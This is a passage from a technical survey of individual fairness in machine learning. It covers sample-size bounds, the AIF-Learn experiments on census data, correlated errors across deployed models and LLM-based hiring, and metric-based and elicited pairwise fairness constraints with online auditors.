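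With $\alpha=0.1$, as earlier, $6\alpha$ is 0.6. If the common rate is 20%, someone whose decisions are wrong 80% of the time therefore still counts as fairly treated. Keeping people within 5 percentage points of the common rate would require $\alpha=1/120$. The bound on the number of tasks contains $1/\alpha^4$, so this would take about 20,000 times as many tasks.

The version for false positives can need far more tasks. Its bound on the number of tasks has an extra factor of $1/\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the lowest probability, across the population, that a person's true label on a random task is negative. If one person is truly negative on only one task in 100, the bound rises by a factor of 10,000. If someone is never truly negative, no number of tasks is enough.

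### Why more tasks call for more people

The number of people needed grows in proportion to the number of tasks because the algorithm learns a separate classifier for each task. Each classifier could fit quirks of the people in the training sample that don't recur in the population.

The proof compares the training sample with an imaginary second sample of the same size and counts the different sets of decisions possible on these $2n$ people. The classifiers in the class can produce at most about $(2n)^{d_{\mathcal H}}$ of them. If each of the $m$ tasks uses a mixture of $r$ classifiers, there are about $(2n)^{d_{\mathcal H}rm}$ combinations. For any one combination, the chance that the share of badly treated people differs noticeably between the two samples is at most $4e^{-n\beta^2/8}$. To keep the total of these chances over all combinations small, $n$ has to grow roughly in proportion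 to $d_{\mathcal H}rm/\beta^2$.

Adding people raises the number of tasks needed much more slowly. The algorithm handles a new task with stored weights, and each round uses a fresh batch of tasks to estimate each person's rate under weights that are already fixed. With more people, more estimates must be accurate at once, but the chance of a large error in any one of them falls exponentially with batch size, so batches need to grow only with $\log n$. The number of rounds also grows with $\log n$, which is why the bound contains two logarithms.

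The required number of people grows linearly with the number of tasks, while the required number of tasks grows only logarithmically with the number of people, so both requirements can be met at once. They are still enormous. For $\alpha=0.1$, $\beta=\nu=\delta=0.05$ and linear threshold rules on 20 features (VC dimension 21), with the unstated constants set to 1, 50 tasks would require about 42 million people. But the bound on tasks is essentially the batch requirement from the in-sample theorem, which came to more than six trillion. With that many tasks, the bound on people exceeds $5\times10^{18}$, hundreds of millions of times the world's population.

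### Thinning out the mixture

The count above assumes that each mixture contains only $r$ classifiers. A randomised classifier can spread its probability over the class in infinitely many ways, and the algorithm's mixtures can contain millions of classifiers.

This wouldn't matter for an ordinary error rate, because a mixture's error is the weighted average of its members' errors. If the sample estimates every member's error accurately, it also estimates the mixture's error accurately. But the share of people whose error rates are far from the common rate isn't a weighted average of the members' shares. Suppose classifier 1 is wrong about half the population and classifier 2 is wrong about the other half. Under either one alone, everyone's error rate is 0 or 1, so 100% of people are more than 0.1 away from a common rate of 0.5. If a fair coin chooses between them, everyone's rate is exactly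 0.5 and the share is zero.

Kearns and colleagues therefore approximate each mixture by drawing

$$r=\frac{\log(12nm/\delta)}{2\alpha^2}$$

classifiers from it at random and giving them equal weight. With 200 people, 50 tasks, $\alpha=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, that is about 735 classifiers per task, compared with 6.7 million in the full mixture. With high probability, this changes no training person's error rate by more than $\alpha$, and the same holds for nearly everyone else. These two changes account for the step from $3\alpha$ to $5\alpha$ in the table, and the length of the thinned mixture brings the $\alpha^2$ into the bound on people. The thinning takes place only in the proof, and the algorithm still returns the full mixture.

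### Neighbourhoods as people, census variables as tasks

The experiment was far smaller than the theorems require. Kearns and colleagues again used the Communities and Crime data, with the first 200 neighbourhoods as the individuals. The tasks were the first 50 variables, each converted to a yes-or-no label, and the features were another 20 variables. The oracle was the linear heuristic from the subgroup experiments.

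AIF-Learn ran for 1,000 rounds at several tolerances. Each run eventually settled at the largest spread of individual error rates that its tolerance allowed. At smaller tolerances, individual error rates were closer together and the average error was higher.

AIF-Learn did considerably better than mixtures of the most accurate unconstrained model and random guessing, both on average error and on the errors of individual neighbourhoods. These mixtures were the baseline because replacing some decisions with coin tosses is an easy way to make error rates more equal. Suppose individual error rates run from 0 to 40%, with an average of 15%. Guessing at random half the time narrows the range to between 25% and 45%, but raises the average to 32.5%. AIF-Learn can move errors between neighbourhoods by changing classifiers, while random guessing pulls every rate towards one half.

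The holdout data contained 200 new neighbourhoods and 25 new variables. Kearns and colleagues tested the trained mappings on new neighbourhoods with the old tasks, on the old neighbourhoods with new tasks, and on new neighbourhoods with new tasks. Error and unfairness were higher than in training, but tolerances that gave fairer and less accurate models in training also did so on the holdout data, so the training results could guide the choice of tolerance.

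They acknowledge that their theoretical guarantees are "vacuous" for such a small data set. Error rose much less on the holdout than the theory allows for, and they expect the increase to shrink with more data. The theorems also assume a separate batch of tasks for each round, but fifty tasks can't fill 1,000 separate batches, so the run must have reused tasks between rounds. The only evidence that the equality carries over to new tasks is therefore the holdout result.

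The test on old neighbourhoods with new tasks is easier than it sounds, because the mapping already has the true labels of all 200 training neighbourhoods on each new task. Measuring errors on those same neighbourhoods shows whether the stored weights still equalise the rates. Only the tests on new neighbourhoods show whether the classifier can predict labels it hasn't seen.

Some of the extra unfairness on the holdout may also be noise. If a fixed rule has a true error rate of 20% for everyone and the tasks are independent, individual rates measured on 25 tasks have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. Many people would appear to have rates around 10% or 30% even though everyone's true rate is the same. An auditor of a real system would have the same problem, and would need about 1,600 labelled tasks per person to reduce the standard deviation to 1 point.

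A second experiment used artificial data with a known source of unfairness. Of 200 individuals, 75% belonged to group 1 and the rest to group 2. Each of 50 tasks had a majority and a minority labelling rule, both chosen at random. Members of group 1 had an 80% chance of being labelled by the majority rule, compared with 20% for group 2. A classifier that learned the majority rule perfectly would be wrong about half the time on people labelled by the minority rule, giving error rates of roughly 10% in group 1 and 40% in group 2. AIF-Learn again converged within 1,000 rounds and did better than the mixtures that included random guessing, though this experiment had no held-out data.

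The method worked with an imperfect oracle and far fewer rounds than the theory prescribes, which is encouraging about the optimisation. The results are much weaker evidence about how it would work for people. A neighbourhood is not harmed when a classifier gets one of its census variables wrong. The 50 variables were consecutive columns of one data set, not independent draws from a population of decisions, and many census variables measure related things, such as income and poverty. Census data are also nearly complete for every neighbourhood, whereas a bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it lends to them, and it rarely knows how they fared with other lenders. Training alone used 10,000 true labels, one for each neighbourhood on each task, and few organisations could assemble the equivalent for people.

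### Commercial systems that fail on the same cases

Researchers have measured how often every available deployed system gets the same case wrong, which is more limited than measuring individual rates. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) used an audit of commercial systems from companies including Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The audit covered eleven data sets of text, images and speech from 2020 to 2022, with three competing systems for each kind of data.

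They compare how often all three systems fail together with how often that would happen if their errors were independent. The last column gives the ratio of the two, as Bommasani and colleagues define it.

| Data set and task | Error rates of the three systems | Expected rate of failure by all three | Observed rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIGIT, spoken digits | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% | 4.9 |
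| FER+, facial expressions | 15.6%, 31.6%, 32.3% | 1.6% | 6.6% | 4.1 |
| IMDB, sentiment of reviews | 13.6%, 21.9%, 48.4% | 1.4% | 4.3% | 3.0 |
| WAIMAI, sentiment of reviews | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% | 22 |

The observed rate was higher than expected on all eleven data sets. It was often about half the error rate of the best system, so switching away from that system would fix only about half of its mistakes.

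Improving one system did little for the cases that every system got wrong. When a system improved from one year to the next, cases that both its competitors got wrong made up 27% of the errors it could have corrected, but only 10% of those it did correct. Amazon's system, for example, improved by a net 303 reviews on WAIMAI between 2020 and 2021. It corrected 78 reviews that all three systems had misclassified, but it also made new mistakes on 78 reviews that both its competitors had been getting wrong.

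Systems may fail on the same cases because those cases are hard. On the facial expression data, all three systems failed together more often when human annotators disagreed, although they also did so on some images where the annotators all agreed. Toups and colleagues found that systems failing independently would produce the general pattern if about a quarter of cases were around 3.5 times as hard as average. They couldn't test whether shared training data or model designs were responsible, because the companies disclose too little. Developers' habits may also contribute. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, argue that developers who adopt popular models and settings without checking that they suit the application end up with systems that behave alike.

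None of this measures an individual error rate across tasks, because an "individual" in this audit is one recording, image or review, and nobody followed the people behind them from one task to another. A high ratio also doesn't prove that individual rates are unequal. For example, three systems could each have an error rate of 10% because a fifth of people have a 50% chance of an error from each system and the rest have none. If the errors are independent for each person, all three systems fail 2.5% of people, which is 25 times the expected 0.1%. But the ratio would be even higher, at 100, if everyone had the same 10% risk and the three systems always failed together.

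Bommasani and colleagues define their ratio broadly enough to include different tasks for the same person, so researchers with the data could report it alongside individual rates. They note, however, that privacy often prevents researchers from linking a person's records. Their experiments with foundation models suggest that developers have some control over how much failures cluster. Training only a simple final layer on top of a shared model consistently clustered failures more than retraining the whole model for each task did.

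Toups and colleagues compared two well-known models with two dermatologists on 656 photographs of skin lesions, using biopsies as the true labels. Both pairs failed on the same images more often than they would have if their errors were independent, and the excess was larger for the dermatologists. On the darkest skin, the models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than expected under independence, but on the lightest skin they did so 1.5 points less often. The dermatologists showed no significant difference by skin tone. These are group rates, not individual ones, but they reveal a disparity that the models' separate error rates would not show.

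### Language models as recruiters

Job applicants are often assessed by many employers. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) describes a common concern that if all employers use the same algorithm, an applicant it rates poorly may be shut out of the job market. Large language models can read CVs, and they make this concern more pressing because even models from competing companies make similar mistakes.

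*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared different models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. Among 349 models on a set of 12,032 questions with more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Pairs of more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies and had different designs. However, these agreement rates can't be used to work out the error rate for any individual person.

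In the same study, 20 language models rated 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions. In a simulated market, each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants whom its model rated highest. When 20 firms each used a different model, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had chosen at random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, and the calculation doesn't separate them from good applicants whom every model underrated.

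Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) come closer to measuring an individual rate in *Monocultural Biases*. They gave language models a job advert and two invented applicants and asked which one to call for an interview. They varied the name and graduation date of one applicant in each pair to signal race, sex and age. Each model judged every version 20 times, ten with the applicants in each order. This produces a rejection rate for one applicant and one model, averaged over the model's random draws.

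An applicant counted as excluded if at least nine of ten models chose them less than half the time. If each model independently had an equal chance of favouring either applicant, about 1% of applicants would be excluded. Bone and colleagues tested each model before and after post-training, the additional training that turns a text predictor into a usable assistant.

| | Before post-training | After post-training |
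|---|---|---|
| All applicants excluded | 5.6% | 17.3% |
| Least excluded demographic group | 2.9% | 12.2% |
| Most excluded demographic group | 8.3% | 21.7% |

Most of the overall increase seems to come from closer agreement about qualifications. Measures of how well an applicant's skills, degree and job titles matched the advert explained 9.3% of the variation in decisions before post-training and 16.5% after it. The differences between groups are harder to defend, since the versions of an applicant differed only in name and graduation date. After post-training, the models excluded 20.1% of older applicants and 14.5% of younger ones. These are rates of rejection rather than error, because there is no true label for who deserved the interview. One applicant in each pair had to be rejected, so a weaker applicant who is rejected every time in favour of the same rival hasn't necessarily been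 wronged.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, object to inferring exclusion from rejection. If there are 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people will go without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. When a firm's top-ranked candidate takes its job, the next firm using the same ranking hires the runner-up. With three candidates, two jobs and random rankings, each candidate has a one in three chance of ending up jobless either way. Sharing an algorithm may change who goes without a job, and it could make the exclusion of a whole social group more or less likely, depending on how biased the available algorithms are.

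Simulations by Kim and colleagues support part of this argument. In one market, 60 applicants competed for 30 jobs, one at each firm. When all the firms used the same model, applicants who found a job got one they liked better, because the favoured applicants had more offers to choose from. Sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled an applicant's chance of a job when the firms shared a model, but raised it about sevenfold when they chose at random. Random selection therefore gives a large advantage to people with time to apply widely.

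This is a good reason not to read the 17.3% as a forecast of unemployment, but it is weaker where the number of favourable decisions isn't fixed. If every speech system fails to recognise one user's speech, or every diagnostic model misses the same cancer, nobody else gets a favourable decision as a result.

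## Limits on how often pairs of people are treated unequally

Limits on pairs don't require true labels, so they can cover people such as the job applicants those language models rejected. They compare two people's chances of acceptance and work even if each person faces only one decision. But someone has to decide which people are comparable and how much their chances may differ.

### Metric fairness as a linear program

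As before, $p(x)$ is a person's chance of acceptance under a randomised classifier. Dwork and colleagues assume a function $d$, the metric, that gives every pair of people a distance between 0 (the same for the task at hand) and 1 (completely different). Metric fairness is the condition

$$|p(x)-p(x')|\le d(x,x')\quad\text{for every pair } x,x'.$$

Under this rule, called a Lipschitz condition, two people at distance 0 must have the same chance of acceptance, while the chances of two people at distance 1 can differ by any amount.

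Each pair gives two linear inequalities, one for each direction. Suppose A and B are at distance 0.1 from each other and C is at distance 0.4 from both. The rows are

$$\begin{aligned}
p_A-p_B&\le0.1, & p_A-p_C&\le0.4, & p_B-p_C&\le0.4,\\
p_B-p_A&\le0.1, & p_C-p_A&\le0.4, & p_C-p_B&\le0.4.
\end{aligned}$$

If A and B would repay a loan and C would default, the expected number of mistakes is $(1-p_A)+(1-p_B)+p_C$, which is also linear.

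| | Perfect classifier | Accept everyone | Best metric-fair classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's chance | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B's chance | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C's chance | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Error | 0% | 33.3% | 20% |
| Metric-fair | no | yes | yes |

Reducing C's chance below 0.6 would force A's and B's chances down by the same amount, which would lose twice as much accuracy as it gained. If B would default too, A's chance can exceed B's by only 0.1, so the lowest possible error rises to 30%, barely better than the 33.3% from rejecting everyone. Metric fairness therefore reduces accuracy only a little when people who are close under the metric have the same true labels, and much more when they don't.

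A solution always exists, because giving everyone the same chance satisfies every constraint. Dwork and colleagues show that the program's size grows only polynomially with the number of people, although 10,000 people form about 50 million pairs. The solution covers only the people in the program, so a lender has to extend it to new applicants.

In the intended division of labour, a regulator or civil rights organisation proposes a public metric and the company chooses what to optimise. Two advertisers could use the same metric even if one wants customers with good credit and the other wants customers with poor credit.

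### Where the distances come from

Dwork and colleagues call justifying the metric one of the most challenging aspects of their framework, and expect that in practice the metric will be society's best current approximation. More than a decade later, *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (2026) still lists this as a recurring challenge. Credit scores imply a metric, but a lender that measures similarity by its own credit score will find nothing wrong with decisions that follow the score, even if the score is unfair.

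Metric fairness has a practical advantage over group constraints. In *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) point out that it doesn't require data on anyone's race or sex, which privacy law may prevent a company from collecting. They also warn that it can widen gaps between groups.

One approach is to learn the metric from human judgments. Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, ask experts whether person $i$ is more like person $j$ or person $k$, which is easier to answer than how far apart two people are. They assume the experts have in mind a Mahalanobis distance, a weighted distance in which some features and combinations of features count more than others. They also allow for mistakes, which are more common when the two distances are similar. If the squared distances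 are 1 and 3, for example, an expert names the nearer person with probability $e^3/(e^1+e^3)$, or 88%.

Their algorithm provably recovers the weights, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ people. In the experiments, neural networks trained to be fair under the learned metric were equally fair under the true one to within 1%. But the answers all came from a computer that followed a randomly generated metric. With 120 people and half of all possible questions, the algorithm had about 840,000 answers to learn from. The experiments show that the method can find a metric if there is one, but not whether real experts' judgments follow one.

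People may also disagree about which features belong in the metric. *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (2025) proposes an experiment in which crowdworkers see pairs of defendants who are very similar under one version of the metric but have very different risk scores, and judge whether the difference in scores is fair. If they objected significantly more often when the metric included race, that would be a reason to leave race out.

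#### How large a gap is acceptable

Most research has focused on the distance and, according to *Is Fairness Truly Fair?* (2026), has left the tolerance poorly specified. Shah (2026), in *Elicited Adaptation*, asks about the two separately, using COMPAS defendants. Annotators first used profiles that omitted race to judge which defendants were similar. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.55 for black defendants and 0.51 for white defendants, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

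Thirty black and thirty white respondents then each judged 200 pairs of similar defendants, saying whether the gap between the two risk scores was acceptable. The median acceptable gap was 0.039 for black respondents and 0.063 for white respondents. The samples are too small to establish a difference between the panels. Because these are medians, about half of each panel would want a stricter limit.

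Enforcing the limits reduced accuracy only slightly. A model trained with a looser limit of 0.10 violated the respondents' limits on 22% of sampled pairs and had an accuracy of 68.1%. Training with the respondents' own limits reduced violations to 3.4% of pairs and accuracy to 67.2%.

However, Shah also found a much easier way to comply, which was to move every score nine tenths of the way towards 0.5. This eliminated the observed violations without any loss of accuracy, because every score stayed on the same side of 0.5. A court that detains everyone above 0.5 would make the same decisions as before. But the scores became much less informative. Their average squared error rose from 0.211 to 0.244, and giving everyone a score of 0.5 would produce an error of 0.25. A limit on gaps between scores therefore protects people only if the final decision uses the scores as probabilities. If the decision-maker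 applies a cutoff, the limit has to apply to the decisions.

Uncertainty about the right standard can also require larger changes to people's chances. Suppose four loan applicants have approval chances of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. One panel wants a gap of at most 1/6 between the first two and between the last two, while another wants this limit only for the middle two. A lender can satisfy either panel by changing nobody's chance by more than 1/12. To satisfy both, it has to fit all four chances into a range of 1/2, which means moving the first and last by 1/4, three times as far. Shah proves that with $n$ people, satisfying every possible standard at once can require changing chances by up to $n-1$ times as much as waiting to learn which standard applies.

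### From every pair to almost every pair

Even with a perfect metric, a classifier that satisfies every row in the training data may fail on new people. A small group might not appear in the sample at all, so the data can't reveal whether the classifier discriminates against it. Rothblum and Yona therefore bound the share of random pairs for which the condition fails:

$$\Pr_{x,x'}\big[\,|p(x)-p(x')|>d(x,x')+\gamma\,\big]\le\alpha.$$

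Here $\gamma$ is a small extra allowance for every pair, and $\alpha$ is the violation rate over pairs. When $\alpha=0$ and $\gamma=0$, the definition reduces to metric fairness, except on pairs with probability zero.

Rothblum and Yona translate the violation rate into a guarantee about people. If $\alpha=0.01$, at most 10% of people can be in violation with more than 10% of the population. More generally, at most a share $\alpha_1$ can be in violation with more than a share $\alpha_2$, whenever $\alpha_1\alpha_2\ge\alpha$. Unlike subgroup fairness, this guarantee holds for every sufficiently large group, including groups not listed in advance. But a group that makes up 0.5% of the population, or 500 of 100,000 applicants, could be treated unfairly relative to everyone outside it, because a random pair includes exactly one of its members less than 1% of the time.

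#### What a sample can guarantee

The relaxed condition carries over from a sample to the population. To prove this, Rothblum and Yona divide the sample into separate pairs so that nobody appears twice, which makes the pairs independent. If $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ may grow by $\epsilon_\alpha$ and $\epsilon_\gamma$ outside the sample, the number of people needed is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\epsilon_\alpha^2\,\epsilon_\gamma^2}.$$

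That is 160,000 people if both may grow by 0.05 and 100 million if both may grow by 0.01, ignoring constants and the complexity of the hypothesis class.

Finding the most accurate classifier is harder, because the share of violated pairs isn't linear. If two classifiers each violate a different 1% of pairs by a wide margin, a coin toss between them can violate 2%. Limiting the average amount by which pairs exceed their distance solves this. If the average excess is at most 0.001, no more than 1% of pairs can exceed their distance by more than 0.1, so the classifier satisfies the original constraint with $\alpha=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.1$.

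This gives polynomial-time algorithms for linear predictors, whose acceptance probability is a linear function of the features, and for logistic predictors, whose probability follows an S-shaped curve. For logistic predictors, however, the running time grows exponentially with the steepness of the curve.

With $\alpha=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.1$, the algorithm is only guaranteed to match the accuracy of predictors that satisfy a far stricter constraint, such as $\alpha=\gamma=0.0005$. It might therefore miss a more accurate predictor that just meets the original constraint.

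#### Hidden counterparts

Rothblum and Yona also prove that requiring the exact condition can make an easy problem intractable. In their example, a single yes-or-no feature determines everyone's true label, so there is nothing to learn without a fairness constraint. They construct two metrics. Under the first, everyone is at distance 1 from everyone else, so there is effectively no constraint and the perfect classifier is fair. Under the second, each person has a hidden counterpart at distance 0 with the opposite label. A fair classifier must give both the same chance of a positive prediction, so its error is exactly 50%.

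The construction uses cryptography so that no polynomial-time algorithm can tell the two metrics apart, even when given a full description of the metric. An algorithm that must never violate the second metric can therefore do little better than guess under the first one too. The result assumes, as most of cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

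The relaxed condition avoids the problem because a random pair almost never consists of two counterparts. Rothblum and Yona admit that the metrics are arguably contrived. The result rules out an efficient method that works for every metric, but one may still exist for the metrics a regulator would choose.

### Asking people about pairs

A metric gives a distance for every possible pair, but people may have firm views about particular cases without being able to state a general rule. Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2020) turn such views directly into constraints in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*. They show stakeholders two people and offer four answers: treat them the same, treat the first at least as well as the second, treat the second at least as well as the first, or no constraint.

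Each answer becomes a set of ordered pairs. The pair $(i,j)$ means that $j$ should have at least as good a chance as $i$, and equal treatment requires both $(i,j)$ and $(j,i)$. The answers don't have to be consistent with each other or with any metric, and different stakeholders may contradict one another. Unlike the constraints in metric fairness, these can apply in only one direction.

Let $w_{ij}$ be the share of stakeholders who named the pair $(i,j)$, and let $|A|$ be the number of ordered pairs in the questions. With $p_i$ for person $i$'s chance of a positive label under the randomised classifier $Q$, the program is

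$$\begin{aligned}
\min_{Q,\;\alpha_{ij}\ge0}\quad&\operatorname{err}(Q)\\
\text{subject to}\quad&p_i-p_j\le\gamma+\alpha_{ij}\quad\text{for every ordered pair } (i,j),\\
&\frac1{|A|}\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}\,\alpha_{ij}\le\eta.
\end{aligned}$$

Every pair has an allowance of $\gamma$. The algorithm may let a pair exceed it by an amount $\alpha_{ij}$, but the weighted average of these excess violations must be at most $\eta$. Pairs that nobody named have a weight of zero, so their excess doesn't count toward the average.

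Suppose a bank gives Alice a 50% chance of a loan, Bob an 80% chance and Carol a 90% chance. Half the stakeholders think that Alice should do at least as well as Bob, and 70% think that she should do at least as well as Carol. With $\gamma=0.1$, the gap of 0.3 between Alice and Bob exceeds $\gamma$ by 0.2, which adds $0.5\times0.2=0.1$ to the sum. The gap of 0.4 between Alice and Carol exceeds $\gamma$ by 0.3, which adds $0.7\times0.3=0.21$. Three people make six ordered pairs, so if no stakeholder named the other four pairs, the average is $0.31/6$, or about 0.052, which is within a cap of $\eta=0.07$. With $\gamma=0$, the average would be about 0.072, just over the cap.

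The two limits protect people differently. If $\eta=0$, no named pair may differ by more than $\gamma$. If $\gamma=0$ and $\eta$ is positive, any difference in the wrong direction counts as a violation, but the algorithm can distribute the violations that $\eta$ allows. It will tend to break the constraints that reduce accuracy the most and have the fewest supporters, and nothing prevents one person from bearing most of the violations.

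Jung and colleagues solve the program by the same kind of game as for group rates, with a dual weight for each ordered pair and one more for the cap. The algorithm provably comes within $2\nu$ of the best error after

$$\left(\frac{2C_\lambda\sqrt{\log n}+C_\tau}{\nu}\right)^2$$

oracle calls, where $C_\lambda$ and $C_\tau$ cap the dual weights. For 1,000 people, $\nu=0.05$ and caps of 10, that is about 1.6 million calls, and each constraint may still be off by 0.11. The guarantee for new people concerns the average excess over random pairs, so it doesn't protect any particular pair, much like Rothblum and Yona's.

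### The COMPAS study with 43 students

Jung and colleagues tried this with 43 undergraduates, each of whom saw 50 random pairs of COMPAS defendants. The students saw each defendant's age, sex, race, criminal history and current charge, but not whether the person reoffended. They decided only whether the two defendants should be treated equally. The algorithm then fitted linear threshold rules to all 5,829 records using one student's constraints at a time, with $\eta=0$ and a range of values for $\gamma$. It generally converged quickly, typically within about 1,000 rounds.

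The trade-off between error and fairness varied greatly from student to student. Error rose from about 32% without constraints to 50% under the most demanding ones. For some students, a slight increase in error greatly reduced the permitted gap. For others, the trade-off curve was nearly a straight line, so the algorithm did no better than mixing the most accurate model with random predictions.

Constraints from students who named more pairs tended to cause more error, with a correlation of 0.69 at $\gamma=0.3$. But among students who named about 16 pairs, the error still varied by nearly 8 percentage points. Error had a weaker correlation, 0.49, with the number of pairs in which one defendant reoffended and the other didn't, although these are the pairs that might be expected to raise error. Jung and colleagues conclude that the nature of the constraints matters more than their number.

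Much of the added error probably comes from the hypothesis class. A classifier that could decide each record separately would need to change at most 50 of its 5,829 decisions to treat all 50 pairs equally, which would add less than one percentage point of error. A linear rule can't make such exceptions. To treat a 25-year-old with six prior offences like a 50-year-old with none, it has to change how it weighs age and prior offences for everyone. A more flexible class would satisfy the constraints with much less added error, but it would do so by limiting their effect to the people the students happened to see.

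Combining all the students' 1,432 constraints also produced the worst possible trade-off. Jung and colleagues then set $\gamma=0$ and gradually raised $\eta$, which let the algorithm ignore the most troublesome constraints. Its error fell to that of the unconstrained model when the average violation reached about 25%. They take this to mean that roughly a quarter of the constraints cause all the difficulty. In other words, the most accurate model already treated about three quarters of the pairs as the students wanted.

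Stricter enforcement of the students' constraints also tended to narrow the gap in false positive rates between black and white defendants, but the relationship was much weaker for other pairs of racial groups. All the results are for the training data. The students weren't themselves affected by COMPAS, and Jung and colleagues say the findings shouldn't guide changes to it. Defendants or prison inmates might suggest very different constraints.

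### Learning from an auditor's complaints

Stakeholders can comment only on the cases they see in advance, but a lender's applicants keep changing. A line of work that began in 2018 therefore uses an auditor who reviews decisions as they happen. *Monotone Individual Fairness* (Bechavod, 2024) describes the auditor as someone who may not be able to write down a metric but is likely to recognise unfairness on seeing it.

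In each round, the lender chooses a randomised policy and $k$ people apply. If one applicant's chance of approval exceeds another's by more than the auditor's private distance between them plus a sensitivity $\alpha$, the auditor reports one such pair. The lender learns which pair it was, but not the distance or the size of the violation. It also learns the applicants' true labels. Applicants need not come from a fixed population, so the guarantees hold even if the economy changes or people adapt their applications to the policy.

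The algorithm should keep both its regret and the number of rounds with violations low. Regret here means the extra mistakes it makes compared with the best fixed policy that would never have drawn a complaint. Both totals should grow more slowly than the number of rounds $T$, so that their averages per round approach zero.

Adding the two kinds of loss without weighting them doesn't work, because the lender can change its policy every round and so may make fewer mistakes than the best fixed fair policy. The lower loss from mistakes could then offset a fairness violation in every round. Violations need a larger weight, but the right weight depends on how strict the auditors turn out to be. *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning* (2020) fixes the weight in advance, and the auditor has to report only one violation per round. Bechavod adjusts the weight after each round, which improves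 the bounds.

| Algorithm | True labels the lender sees | Extra mistakes | Rounds with violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning* | all applicants | $T^{7/9}$ | $T^{7/9}$ |
| Bechavod, priority on accuracy | all applicants | $T^{1/2}$ | $T^{3/4}$ |
| Bechavod, balanced | all applicants | $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{2/3}$ |
| Bechavod, partial labels | accepted applicants only | $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{5/6}$ |

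The last row is the most realistic for lending. Over a million rounds, $T^{7/9}$ is about 46,000, $T^{3/4}$ about 32,000 and $T^{5/6}$ 100,000.

These figures omit large constants. With full labels and priority on accuracy, the bound on violations also contains other factors, including $k^{7/4}/\alpha$. For 20 applicants per round and $\alpha=0.1$, this factor alone is about 1,900, so the bound exceeds the total number of rounds until $T$ reaches about 13 trillion. The theorem shows that violations eventually become rare, but not within the number of rounds a bank could realistically run.

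The auditor also has to see each applicant's probability of acceptance, since a single draw can accept one applicant and reject another even if both had the same probability. The algorithm can only draw classifiers from its policy one at a time, so it estimates these probabilities from many draws, each requiring an oracle call. Over a million rounds, the 2020 method needs a million draws per round. Bechavod's method needs about 131,000 for 20 applicants, $\alpha=0.1$ and a 5% chance of failure, still far too many for most uses.

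#### Panels of auditors

A single auditor has too much power over what counts as fair. *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback* (2022) instead uses panels of auditors and shows that a panel's decision on a pair is equivalent to one representative auditor's decision. Bechavod extends this result to any monotone rule, under which an extra objection can never turn a violation into a non-violation.

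Suppose five auditors would accept gaps of up to 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40 between two applicants. When the gap is large enough for one of them to object, all the stricter auditors object too. Under majority rule, the panel therefore objects exactly when the gap exceeds 0.20, the third auditor's limit. A different auditor may be decisive for another pair, but for every pair, some auditor's view matches the panel's, so the algorithm can treat the panel as a single auditor.

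Panels that decide by majority require more work from their members, though. If any auditor can veto a decision alone, each needs to report only one objectionable pair. Under majority rule, three auditors might all object to the same pair but each report a different pair, and the panel would miss the violation. They therefore have to report every pair they object to, which means checking 190 pairs for 20 applicants.

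The constraints apply only within a round. A bank could treat applicants on the same day alike, yet give someone on Tuesday a much worse chance than an identical person had on Monday. Adding constraints across rounds wouldn't solve this because, as Bechavod notes from earlier work, regret would inevitably grow in proportion to $T$.

#### When the limit is known

Learning can be slow even without a hidden metric. *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits* (2026) studies policies whose probabilities must satisfy a fixed Lipschitz limit, with rewards that depend linearly on $d$ features. Learning the rewards contributes about $\sqrt T$ to the regret, and enforcing fairness contributes about $T^{(d-2)/(d-1)}$ when there are at least four features.

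Over a million rounds, again ignoring constants, the first part is 1,000. The second is 10,000 with four features and about 480,000 with twenty. The two parts differ because the reward formula has only $d$ unknown numbers, while a smooth fair policy has to fit the whole boundary between good and bad decisions, which has $d-1$ dimensions.

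## Equal rates or a ceiling on the worst rate

Average individual fairness and the limits on pairs both require people's rates to be close together, as demographic parity and equalised odds do for groups. None of them limits how high the rates may be, so a bank can satisfy them all by deciding every case with a coin toss. Another kind of constraint puts a ceiling on each rate and allows any gaps below it.

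Let $r_a(Q)$ be the error rate of group $a$ under a randomised classifier $Q$, and $r_*(Q)$ the overall error rate. The two constraints on groups are

$$\text{equal rates:}\quad r_a(Q)-r_*(Q)\le\varepsilon,\quad r_*(Q)-r_a(Q)\le\varepsilon;\qquad\text{ceiling:}\quad r_a(Q)\le\zeta.$$

For individual error rates $e_i(p)$ over many tasks, they are

$$\text{equal rates:}\quad e_i(p)-\gamma\le\alpha,\quad \gamma-e_i(p)\le\alpha;\qquad\text{ceiling:}\quad e_i(p)\le\zeta.$$

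All these rows are linear because mixing classifiers averages their error rates. The ceiling leaves out the second row of each pair, which is violated when a rate is too low. If a classifier meets a ceiling, so does any other classifier that is at least as good for everyone, which isn't true of equal-rate constraints.

### Two people at 0.1 and one at 0.4

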